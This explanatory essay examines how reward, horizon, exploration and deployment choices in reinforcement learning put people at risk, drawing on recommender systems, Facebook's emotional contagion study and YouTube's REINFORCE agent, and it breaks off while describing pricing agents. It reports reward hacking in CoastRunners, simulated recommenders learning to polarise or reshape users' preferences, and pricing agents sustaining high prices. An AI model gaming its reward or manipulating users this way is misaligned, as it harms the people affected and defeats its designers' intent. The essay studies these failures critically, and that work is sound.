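# How design choices in reinforcement learning create risks to people when agents act on digital systems

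## How reinforcement learning works and what its designers decide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The system tries something, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Researchers developed much of the method on games and robots, where a bad action can lose a match or dent a machine. Companies have since applied it, or similar methods, to everyday digital systems such as video feeds, online prices, chatbots, and programs that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Actions in these systems affect people, who may be viewers, shoppers, or the owner of a server that the designer never considered. How much harm the actions can do depends a good deal on what the designer chose to score, what the system may try, and where it runs.

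### The learning loop

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains reinforcement learning with an invented video app. A video starts as soon as the user opens the app. The user can swipe to skip it, and if they watch to the end, another one begins. The software that picks the next video is the agent, a system that observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal that someone has set for it. Everything the agent can observe and change is its environment, here the catalogue of videos and the user's behaviour in the app.

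In each turn of the loop, the agent starts with an observation, which here is the user's viewing history: which videos they watched, on which topics, and how much of each. It then picks a video (the action) by applying its policy, the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. If the user watches for four minutes, those four minutes are the reward, the number that training is meant to maximize. The algorithm then updates the policy. In one common family of methods, the policy holds a probability for each candidate video, and the update raises the probability of choices that brought more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that brought less. The loop then repeats with the updated policy and a viewing history that includes the new video.

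A designer could instead write the policy by hand. Gilbert and colleagues suggest a simple policy that always shows recent videos on the topic the user most often watches to the end. It would bore people and never discover a topic they might like more. With reinforcement learning, the designer specifies only the reward and the form of the policy, which takes a user's history and returns a video, and the algorithm finds the rest. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that nobody wrote the resulting rule and possibly nobody knows what it is.

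The update can only use videos that the app has shown. Suppose cookery clips have held one user for four minutes on average, while chess clips, which the app has never shown them, would hold them for seven. An agent that always picks the best topic so far will keep showing cookery and never try chess. Designers therefore make the agent sometimes try actions whose results are uncertain, for instance by picking at random one time in twenty. This is called exploration. Some of those picks will be bad. In an app that shows a million videos a day, the agent would test 50,000 random picks a day on people who only came to watch videos.

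Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, trains a system on labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. For example, a system might use a video's length, topic and popularity to predict how long a user will watch it. The system is judged on accuracy, so it succeeds if it correctly predicts that a user will watch a conspiracy video for forty minutes, and it has not shown the video to anyone. In reinforcement learning, as Gilbert and colleagues put it, the label becomes the objective. The agent chooses which video to show in order to increase watch time, so it partly causes the watch time it learns from.

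In practice, supervised learning and reinforcement learning can be hard to tell apart. A company that ranks videos by predicted watch time, then retrains the predictor on what people watched as a result, has used supervised learning to create much the same feedback loop. According to Gilbert and colleagues, the large social media sites of 2022 still ran mostly on static models adapted to viewing histories, though there was a push inside Google towards reinforcement learning proper.

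### How far ahead the reward counts

A video shown today can affect whether the user comes back tomorrow, so the designer has to say how much tomorrow matters. The usual way is to maximise a discounted sum,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is today's reward, $r_1$ is tomorrow's, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward shrinks with each step into the future. At 0 only today counts. Close to 1, distant days count almost in full. How far ahead consequences count towards reward is the agent's horizon.

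An invented example shows how changing only the discount factor can change what an app shows its users. The reward is minutes watched. Policy A shows the most gripping clips, which earn 10 minutes today but tire the user out, so it earns 2 minutes on each later day. Policy B shows milder clips and earns 6 minutes every day. With a discount factor of 0, only today's reward counts, so A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later days add up to nine times a single day's reward, so A is worth 10 + 2 × 9 = 28 and B is worth 6 + 6 × 9 = 60. The two policies tie at a discount factor of 0.5, where each is worth 12.

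B takes more of the user's time in the long run, and the sum of rewards does not measure whether the user is glad of that, so B is not the considerate policy. With a long horizon, the agent can also gain by changing the user, if showing a video today can make a longer session next week more likely.

Gilbert and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose horizon is too short, so it brakes hard just before every stop sign, wearing out its brakes and alarming nearby drivers. If the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel, which would enrage those drivers. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) observes that researchers in a laboratory commonly adjust the horizon until the agent behaves as they want. Outside the laboratory, the same adjustment determines which problems the agent causes for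 other people.

### Three groups of decisions

The discount factor is one of many settings that designers choose. Gilbert and colleagues sorted these choices into four types, but three broader groups (reward, exploration and deployment) are enough to explain who can get hurt and how.

When designers choose a reward, they decide what the system measures, which harms it leaves out and how far ahead it looks. The designer of the video app chose minutes watched, which leaves out the viewer's lost sleep and anything that happens to the people who appear in the videos. The measure can be a single reading, like that of a clock, or it can come from another program, such as an automatic grader that checks whether an agent has completed a task. In either case, as Lambert and colleagues point out, the reward is written from the agent's side, and it usually leaves out harm to neighbouring systems.

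For exploration, the designer decides which untested actions the agent may try, on whom, and within what limits. The designer can let the app try any video on any user, exclude children's accounts, or cap the number of untested videos each person is shown. Gilbert and colleagues note that this kind of learning is implicitly an experiment on human subjects, and that technology companies do not have to meet the ethical standards that normally govern such experiments.

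Deployment covers where the agent runs and what it can access. An agent that learns in a simulator harms nobody with its mistakes during training, but what it learns carries over only if the simulator resembles the world. Tools and permissions limit the damage an agent can do. For example, software that can only reorder a list cannot delete a file. If the system keeps learning after release, the version people use six months later will differ somewhat from the one the company tested. Lambert and colleagues add that the policy, the stored data and the environment then become so entangled that engineers find it hard to trace a failure to its cause. Other learning agents in the same environment make this harder still, because each agent's behavior changes the conditions the others are learning from.

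### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Watch time is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for something that the designer or the public wants but cannot easily measure, such as enjoyment. Designers mostly use proxies because they have nothing better, and proxies often work well enough. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play a racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found a lagoon off the main course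 where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly. Circling was the better policy under the score as written, and a stronger learner would only have found it sooner. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, a bonus along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and notes that such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus assigns a level to every position and rewards each move by the change in level. A boat that circles back to where it started therefore earns no net bonus, leaving discounting aside.

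The boat's circling in the lagoon harmed nobody, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as unintentional and "post-deployment", although it happened in a benchmark run. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. That may be true for a boat, where a person can see at a glance that something is wrong, but a human rating is also only a proxy for what the designers want.

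Definitions of reward hacking differ over how bad the outcome has to be. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) limits the term to cases where a system pursues the proxy beyond the range of behaviour in which it was a fair guide to the true objective, and gets worse at that objective as a result. The boat meets both this definition and the broader one, which also covers an agent that earns its reward by an unforeseen but harmless trick.

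### When the proxy leaves something out

The boat is a single example, so it does not show how general the problem is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to find when an incomplete proxy must lead to a bad outcome. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person cannot write down everything they value, so they give the agent a fixed proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

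They first proved that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

How bad this is depends on a further condition, compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimising the proxy will bring overall value below any given level, however low, if the minimum of some missing attribute is low enough for that level. This holds whichever attributes the designer leaves out and whatever algorithm the agent uses, provided it optimises to the limit.

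Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender whose designer values four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety, and the health of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, overall value rises at first, levels off, and then drops.

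If every floor is zero, the best possible split is 5 for each of the four attributes, for a total of 20. The split that maximises the proxy is about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for variety and community health, for a total of 14.1. An app that began with variety and community health at 6 and revenue and engagement at 3 would fall from 18 to 14.1 when the proxy is optimised.

But an app that began at 3 on every attribute had a total of 12, so the same optimisation improved it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, objects more generally that the theorem implies harm only if the floors are low enough, and they might not be. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even where there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth's alternative condition seems easier to apply to a real case.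 It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that any world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. With community health at zero, the other three attributes can total at most 17.3, so the app that began at 18 meets this condition and the app that began at 12 does not.

Both versions of the theorem concern the long run, and neither shows when gains turn to losses, so an engineer who sees an app's metrics rising cannot use the theorem to tell whether that turn has already happened. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions: keep the agent from disturbing the attributes outside the proxy, or revise the proxy at intervals, provided the agent does not change the world faster than people can react. Neth replies that revising the proxy this way would require measuring the attributes that were too hard to measure in the first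 place, and considers a weaker rule of stopping when things get worse, which still requires someone to notice that they have.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can count everything people value and still fail because it gets the trade-offs wrong. In one example, a restaurant agent has reliable data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and its score rises with both. If the score favours meals strongly enough, the agent will still buy cheap ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely. The theorems prove that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned.

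### What makes a digital environment open-ended

An environment is open-ended when its designer cannot list in advance the actions available or the people affected. CoastRunners has a fixed track, a few controls and no people in the other boats, so a patient designer could come close to listing what the agent can do and what it can hit. The video app is partly open-ended. Its only action is to pick a video, but strangers add videos all day, and the designer doesn't know who will be watching or in what state of mind. For an agent with a command line, an action is any text it can type. There are more than $10^{39}$ possible strings of just twenty printable characters, and while nearly all of them do nothing, a few will reach a computer that belongs to someone else.

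Testing an agent's values does not scale to large systems. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent can value the other three settings exactly as people do and still rank the collision highest, and a test that tolerates one error in four will pass it. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and a single error among them can be enough to make the agent choose a collision.

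Researchers often try to make an agent safe by subtracting reward for particular harmful actions. Lambert and colleagues point out that the designer then has to anticipate when the crucial action will come. This is feasible for a robot arm that might carry a glass of water over sensitive equipment. For an agent with a web browser, the designer would have to write penalties covering servers, forms and people that nobody has thought of. The opposite approach is to list the few sites the agent may reach and block everything else. This makes the open environment more like a closed one, such as a race track, but it also removes much of what makes the agent useful.

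## Recommendation systems that experiment on users, since 2014

A feed that explores shows untested recommendations to people who came to read or watch something. The public argument about whether companies may experiment on their users began with a Facebook study that did not use reinforcement learning.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether the mood of the posts people see changes the mood of the posts they write. For one week in January 2012, in an experiment on 689,003 people, Facebook's News Feed left out some friends' posts with positive words for one group of users and some with negative words for another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID, but stayed visible on the friend's own page.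 For control groups, the feed left out a similar share of posts at random.

Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of all the words they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects is about one word in a thousand. The software counted words from a list, so it did not measure how people felt. People also wrote less when their feeds contained fewer emotional posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words than their controls.

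Facebook did not ask participants for permission, but Kramer and colleagues held that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Two of the three researchers had ties to Cornell University, but its ethics board decided that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Within weeks, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, attached a warning to the article, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). He defended the decision to publish and noted that the federal rule on research with human subjects did not bind a private company, but he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

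Researchers can study the same question without changing anyone's feed. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) cited the ethical problem with manipulation and instead observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week, comparing the tweets those users saw with the tweets they wrote. This gives weaker evidence about causes, because friends who sound alike may be reacting to the same football match.

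The Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a health-law centre at Harvard, published a defence of tests like Facebook's, arguing that companies constantly impose untested changes on all their users and few people object. People do object when a company gives half its users version A and half version B to find out which is better, although testing may be more ethical. Facebook was going to filter the News Feed anyway, and if it had changed the filter for all users on a hunch, nobody would have learned what the change did.

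This argument is good for a single comparison between two versions that somebody has looked at, but weaker for software that runs experiments by itself. Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised this problem in 2016 in *Exploring or Exploiting*, while working with Microsoft on what they called autonomous experimentation. They asked how such systems should be designed, how they affect users, and why some common safeguards do not work on them. An ordinary A/B test has two versions, an end date and a person who reads the result. An exploring agent decides which video to try on which user, learns from the response and continues indefinitely. A consent form cannot describe a treatment that the agent has not chosen yet, and an ethics board cannot review a million treatments a day.

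In their slides on *Social and Ethical Implications of Autonomous Experimentation in AI*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues also asked for risk to be distributed fairly. When an agent experiments with a bad recommendation, the user who receives it gets no benefit, but the next user gets a better one. This is reasonably fair if everyone takes a turn, but less so if the agent keeps experimenting on the same people.

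### The platforms' case for exploration

A feed that never explores also harms people. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, describes the problem. Because the system learns only from responses to what it has already shown, people see a narrower range of videos, and most new videos never find an audience, however good they are.

Engineers had found it hard to prove that exploration helps, because it tends to look useless or harmful in a normal A/B test. Showing people videos the system is unsure about often lowers engagement in the short run. Exploration helps the system discover good videos, but both groups in the test share the same catalogue, so the group without exploration gets the discoveries too. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 per cent of users would see only their own 5 per cent of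 the catalogue.

The experiment ran on what the paper describes as one of the largest short-form video platforms. In the exploring group, the system reserved some places in the feed for videos that were new or had few viewers. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it lost its reserved place and had to compete with all other videos. Over three months, the number of videos that earned at least 10,000 further positive reactions was about 48 per cent higher in the exploring group. For videos with more than ten million, the increase was 54 per cent.

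To find out whether viewers benefit from a larger stock of such videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell, and it fell further the more videos they hid and the longer they hid them. This evidence is a little indirect, because removing random videos is different from failing to discover new ones, and satisfaction here is a model's prediction of how users would answer a survey.

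A third experiment tested exploration on viewers. The ordinary system scored each video by how likely the user was to finish it. The exploring version replaced that score with a random draw from a range of plausible scores. The range was wider when the model's prediction was less certain, so an obscure video sometimes drew a high score and was shown. Over six weeks, positive reactions to fresh videos rose by between 1.2 and 2.6 per cent depending on the videos' age, users responded well to 1.25 per cent more topics, and the number of satisfied users rose.

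Su and colleagues also have some evidence on which users bear the risk. The model's predictions were less certain for new and unpopular videos, but about equally certain for heavy and light users, so the exploration did not fall mainly on newcomers. They did not report the same check for children or for people in a bad state of mind. They measured the downside of exploration as lost engagement, so if an untested video upsets someone who still watches it to the end, the system records a success.

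### Reinforcement learning enters production

Most feeds in these years ran on supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many recommenders learn to predict a user's immediate response, such as a click or a purchase. The algorithms that critics blame for harms between 2014 and 2020 were usually of this kind, so those harms are not necessarily evidence about reinforcement learning. They may still be evidence about the choice of reward, since a model that predicts watch time and an agent that maximises it use the same proxy.

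YouTube is the best-documented exception. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google put an agent into YouTube's live recommender. The agent is trained with REINFORCE, an old algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. It observes a user's history of recommendations, clicks and watch time, and acts by nominating videos from a catalogue of millions. The reward depends on what the user does next, and is zero for a recommended video that the user does not click. The agent adds up rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. It is one of many programs that nominate videos for the home page and the side panel, and a separate model ranks all the nominations before users see them.

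The engineers did not train the agent in a simulator because they thought a realistic one was out of reach. "Observing reward requires giving a real recommendation to a real user", they wrote. The agent also could not update after every video. It learned mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, and those logs are skewed because a recommender shows the videos it ranks highest far more often than anything else.

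Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that shows the worst item most often and the best one least often. An agent that learns naively from those logs chooses each item in proportion to its value times how often the old policy showed it. It would pick the best item less than 5 per cent of the time and favour those of middling value. The remedy is to weight each record by the new policy's probability of making that choice, divided by the old policy's probability. If the new policy would show a video with probability 0.2 and the old one showed it with probability 0.02, the record counts ten times as much. With this correction, the agent learns to choose the best item regardless of how the old policy behaved.

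On the live site, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the old favourites. It did not measurably change how long people watched, but they viewed 0.53 per cent more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. That may be right, but people also open more videos when they cannot find one they like. Because YouTube shows a whole page of videos at once, a further correction had the agent look for several good videos instead of a single best guess. This raised watch time by 0.85 per cent and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent, which Chen and colleagues also counted as an improvement.

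The engineers limited how far the agent could explore. It kept some of its top choices and drew the rest at random from other videos that it already rated highly. They ruled out random picks from the whole catalogue, because these would probably have given many users inappropriate recommendations. In one test, they served 5 per cent of users this way and trained a model on the results. Watch time in the test group rose slightly, by 0.07 per cent.

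The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) brought the system to public attention and called it "a kind of long-term addiction machine". In a talk that year, the lead researcher, Minmin Chen, had described it as YouTube's most successful launch in two years, with views across the site up by nearly 1 per cent, and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". A YouTube spokesman confirmed the use of reinforcement learning but disputed that it was the most successful change. He said its purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards popular videos. The published paper supports his account of the correction's purpose, but it also reflects the ambition Chen described, presenting the agent as a way to maximise each user's long-term satisfaction, which its experiments measured mostly by watch time.

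Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide when to send people phone notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's general platform for applying reinforcement learning, with notifications as the main example. Facebook had previously filtered notifications with supervised models that predicted whether a person would click and whether the notification would lead to a "meaningful interaction". These models missed effects that appeared much later and credited notifications with visits that would have happened anyway.

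The new agent has two actions, send and drop. It receives reward for the person's activity on Facebook and is penalized for each notification it sends. For every candidate notification, it estimates the total future reward after sending and after dropping, and it sends only if the difference is large enough. If someone opens the app every morning regardless, the difference is small and the agent drops the notification. This is probably an improvement for that person. But Facebook, not the recipient, sets the penalty, based on its own estimate of how bad an interruption is.

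Facebook retrained the agent daily on the results of its decisions, which included some exploration. The agent at first performed as well as the old system and soon outperformed it. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in activity for certain types of notification but give no figure. A second agent decided when to notify people who manage Facebook pages, using several weeks of data. It learned to identify managers who would stay active long term if Facebook kept notifying them, and the company's daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity rose.

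In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to rewrite advertisers' copy. The action is a piece of text, and the reward is a second model's prediction, based on past advertisements, of how well that text will attract clicks. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7 per cent higher than with a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers chose to use the tool, but the people whose clicks supplied the reward had no say in it. Meta also cannot learn from a click whether the buyer was pleased with the purchase.

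*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the YouTube approach. The agent still learns only from logs, with no access to live users during training. Chen and colleagues had corrected each choice separately, which ignores how a different recommender's earlier choices would have changed what the user did next. The newer method multiplies the corrections along a series of choices, so it more closely reflects a whole session under the new policy. This makes it better suited to an agent that plans several videos ahead.

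### Why a long horizon can reward changing the user

An agent that looks ahead can increase its reward from a user by getting better at finding what the user likes, or by changing what the user likes to something easier to supply.

Take an invented feed whose reward is some measure of engagement. If it serves the user's present tastes, it earns 6 a day for ever. Alternatively it can push a new kind of material that the user does not much care for yet. It then earns only 4 a day for three days, but by the fourth day the user has acquired the taste, and the feed earns 9 a day from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, serving present tastes is worth

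$$\frac{6}{1-0.9} = 60$$

and shifting them is worth

$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \frac{9(0.9)^3}{1-0.9} \approx 76.$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, serving the user's present tastes is worth 12 and shifting them is worth 9.25. Above a discount factor of about 0.74, shifting them is worth more, so an agent that has learned these values will do it. The agent only has to learn that certain sequences of videos lead to higher reward, which doesn't require a concept of persuasion.

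The feed's reward goes from 6 to 9 whether the user's new taste is for opera or for videos claiming that the neighbours are plotting against them. Banning all preference shifts would also rule out the extra topics that Su and colleagues counted among the benefits of exploration, which many users presumably welcomed.

YouTube's published horizon of 4 to 10 hours would rule out the plan in the example. An agent that ignores rewards from tomorrow onward compares only 6 with 4, so it serves present tastes. "Long-term addiction machine" therefore describes the agent in the paper poorly, at least in terms of its own reward. But an agent with a horizon of several hours could still draw somebody into a subject over an evening.

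Choosing between versions of a recommender can also introduce a longer horizon, in a less obvious way. Suppose engineers test several versions of a short-horizon recommender for six weeks each and keep the one with the best figures. If one version happens to shift users' tastes in a profitable direction, it will win, and the engineers will build the next version on it. The whole process then has a six-week horizon, whatever discount factor the code contains.

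Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied a version of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learning system changes the population it learns from. In their simulated recommender, an outer algorithm compared many learners, copied the successful ones and adjusted their settings. This could lead learners to improve their scores by changing the simulated users, even though each learner's own objective gave it no explicit reason to do so. As a remedy, Krueger and his colleagues regularly moved learners between groups of users, so that a learner that changed its users would not be there to benefit. This worked in their tests, but a real platform would have to keep separate populations of users apart, which is hard when they all talk to each other.

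In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh studied agents with an explicit long-term reward. They used causal diagrams to show that the standard set-up gives the agent an incentive to influence users' opinions to increase later engagement. They then simulated a feed of political material and trained an agent with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, much as Facebook's notification agent does. The agent consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations. Polarised users were easier to please afterwards, because the agent could rely on one kind of material.

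In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to detect recommenders that manipulate users' preferences before their release. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how an undeployed recommender would change users' preferences. They compared the predicted changes with a baseline of "safe shifts", such as the way preferences would drift without interference from the system, and penalised the agent for straying too far from it. In simulation, the penalised agent avoided manipulative strategies and still produced engagement. However, somebody has to choose the baseline, and people's tastes always develop under some influence. A strict baseline would also penalise a recommender for helping someone develop a taste for opera.

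All three studies used simulated users. This is a more serious limit than in most simulations, because the agents exploited rules that the researchers had written for how users' tastes respond to what they see. The results show that ordinary learning algorithms will find and use a profitable preference shift when one exists, but they cannot show that real people's tastes shift far enough, fast enough and profitably enough for this to happen. The change of one word in a thousand in Facebook's experiment suggests that a week of mild filtering has little effect, although that filter was not optimised to change users, and years of personalised recommendations might do more.

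### Evidence from real users

Caleb Cain, the central figure in the Times article, started watching far-right videos in late 2014, after YouTube recommended a self-help video by a political commentator. He gave the newspaper a log of more than 12,000 videos. In 2016 he watched nearly 4,000, more than twice as many as the year before, and most of what he watched came from far-right channels. In 2018, YouTube began recommending left-wing creators who imitated the style of right-wing ones, and he gradually changed his mind again.

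The dates in his story do not fit well with blaming reinforcement learning, though the story is often told that way. The Times traces the earlier part to two changes. In March 2012, YouTube began to give more weight to watch time and less to clicks, and in 2015 Google started to build neural networks into the recommender. According to the article, the researchers turned to reinforcement learning later, because the neural networks kept showing people the same sort of thing until they got bored. The log is evidence against watch time as a proxy, if it is evidence against any design choice. It also covers only one man, who told the newspaper that the videos gave him a sense of belonging.

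Audits of YouTube have reached different conclusions about how common such cases are. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the site was more likely to steer people away from extremist material than towards it, and Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) presents this as the consensus of recent research. Their audit covered recommendations to viewers who had not logged in, so it could not observe how YouTube uses a long personal history like Cain's.

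Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a New York University group's audit with real users, which found that the recommender did not lead the great majority into extremism but did push them into a gradually narrower ideological range. Tech Policy Press' *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem* focuses on people whose experience is not visible in an average. In an audit by another team, also led by a researcher named Chen, YouTube recommended harmful videos mainly to people who already subscribed to such channels. About half of the recommendations shown next to harmful videos led to more of them.

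These findings can be reconciled, because a recommender can avoid steering most viewers toward extreme videos and still keep supplying them to a small group that has already sought them out. But the audits provide little evidence about the years when Cain was watching. The Markup reports that YouTube announced in 2019 that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, such as false claims about miracle cures. Audits after that date therefore test a recommender that the company had already altered in response to criticism. YouTube officials told The New York Times that internal tests showed viewers of extreme videos receiving more moderate recommendations on average, but declined to share the data.

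An outside audit also cannot isolate the REINFORCE agent's influence, because the auditor sees only the final list of videos. The agent selects some candidate videos, other programs select others, and a ranking model sorts them all.

Meta and academic researchers together ran the largest experiments on feeds during the 2020 US election. One of them, reported by Guess and colleagues in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), replaced the usual feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change.

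That result is evidence against the simple claim that engagement ranking polarises people within months, but it is weaker evidence against slower effects. The participants' friends kept their usual feeds and went on posting whatever those feeds encouraged. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. The test also lasted only three months, so it could not detect changes in users' tastes that take longer to form.

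*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect on what people see. In early 2023, the researchers collected the posts that Twitter's engagement-based feed showed a group of users and the posts those users would have seen in chronological order, then asked the users about both. The engagement-based feed contained more posts that expressed anger and hostility towards political opponents, and these posts left readers with a worse opinion of the other side. Readers did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked for them. According to code that Twitter published that spring, the feed ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions such as likes and replies. The study is therefore good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what users want, although the system it examined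 used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

The study was possible because Twitter, now X, lets users switch to a chronological feed. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments Are the Best Kind of Transparency* points out that researchers who rely on such controls can test only the alternatives a platform already offers. Browser extensions let them test more, but don't work in mobile apps, which by some estimates account for more than 80 per cent of social media use. Testing the preference-shift argument directly would require running the same recommender with a short and a long horizon for many months, and periodically asking users what they want and whether they are glad of it. Only a platform could run that experiment, and it would have to ask its users for consent.

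## Pricing agents that learn in the same market, since 2018

A pricing agent learns from its customers and its competitors, whose prices may also come from learning agents. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. In 2018, competition authorities in Canada and Britain published papers on whether such software could keep prices high without being instructed to. If it can, shoppers pay more, and no agent's reward accounts for their losses.

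### Why undercutting can stop paying

In a hypothetical town, two petrol stations each set a price every morning. Each earns 10 a day if both charge a high price, and 6 if both charge the competitive price, at which neither can gain by changing its price alone. A station that slightly undercuts a high-priced rival takes most of the customers and earns 15 that day. If the rival never reacts, undercutting is profitable, and once both stations do it, the price falls to the competitive level.

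Now suppose that after any price cut, both stations charge the competitive price for two days and then return to the high price. The station that cuts its price gains 5 today and loses 4 on each of the next two days. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses count as 3.6 and 3.2, which together outweigh the gain. With a discount factor of 0.5, they count as 2 and 1, so the cut is profitable. The cut stops being profitable at a discount factor of about 0.72. The high price can therefore last even though each agent maximises only its own profit, as long as the agents can see each other's prices and their horizon is long enough.

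Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices that sellers sustain through rewards and punishments, where the punishment is a lower price. Prices can also be high because the agents have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues thought this less worrying, since a seller would probably soon get rid of software that missed easy profits.

### Two sellers that learn from scratch

Calvano and colleagues put two agents in a simulated market where each sells a slightly different product and customers respond to both prices. The agents start with no information about demand and cannot send each other messages. Each chooses from 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the price a monopolist would charge.

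The agents use Q-learning. Each keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. The situation is the pair of prices charged in the last period, which is all the agent remembers. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. One period of memory can be enough to follow a price war, because the last prices can show how far it has gone.

Each entry estimates the discounted profit from charging a given price in a given situation and choosing the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period, the agent updates only the entry it has just used:

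$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit just earned, $s'$ the new situation and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The learning rate $\alpha$, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much weight the new result gets.

With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the high price in the petrol example is worth 100, while undercutting is worth 98.2. An agent might have learned to value undercutting at 110 while its rival was still pricing at random. Even if all the agent's other estimates were right, one more trial would lower this value only to 108.2, and it would take twelve trials to bring it below 100.

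The agents therefore need to explore a lot. In period $t$, each picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment $\beta$ was 0.000004, so every price is random at first, about 67 per cent are random after 100,000 periods, and about 2 per cent after a million. A session ends when neither agent's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods.

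To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used an index they call the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

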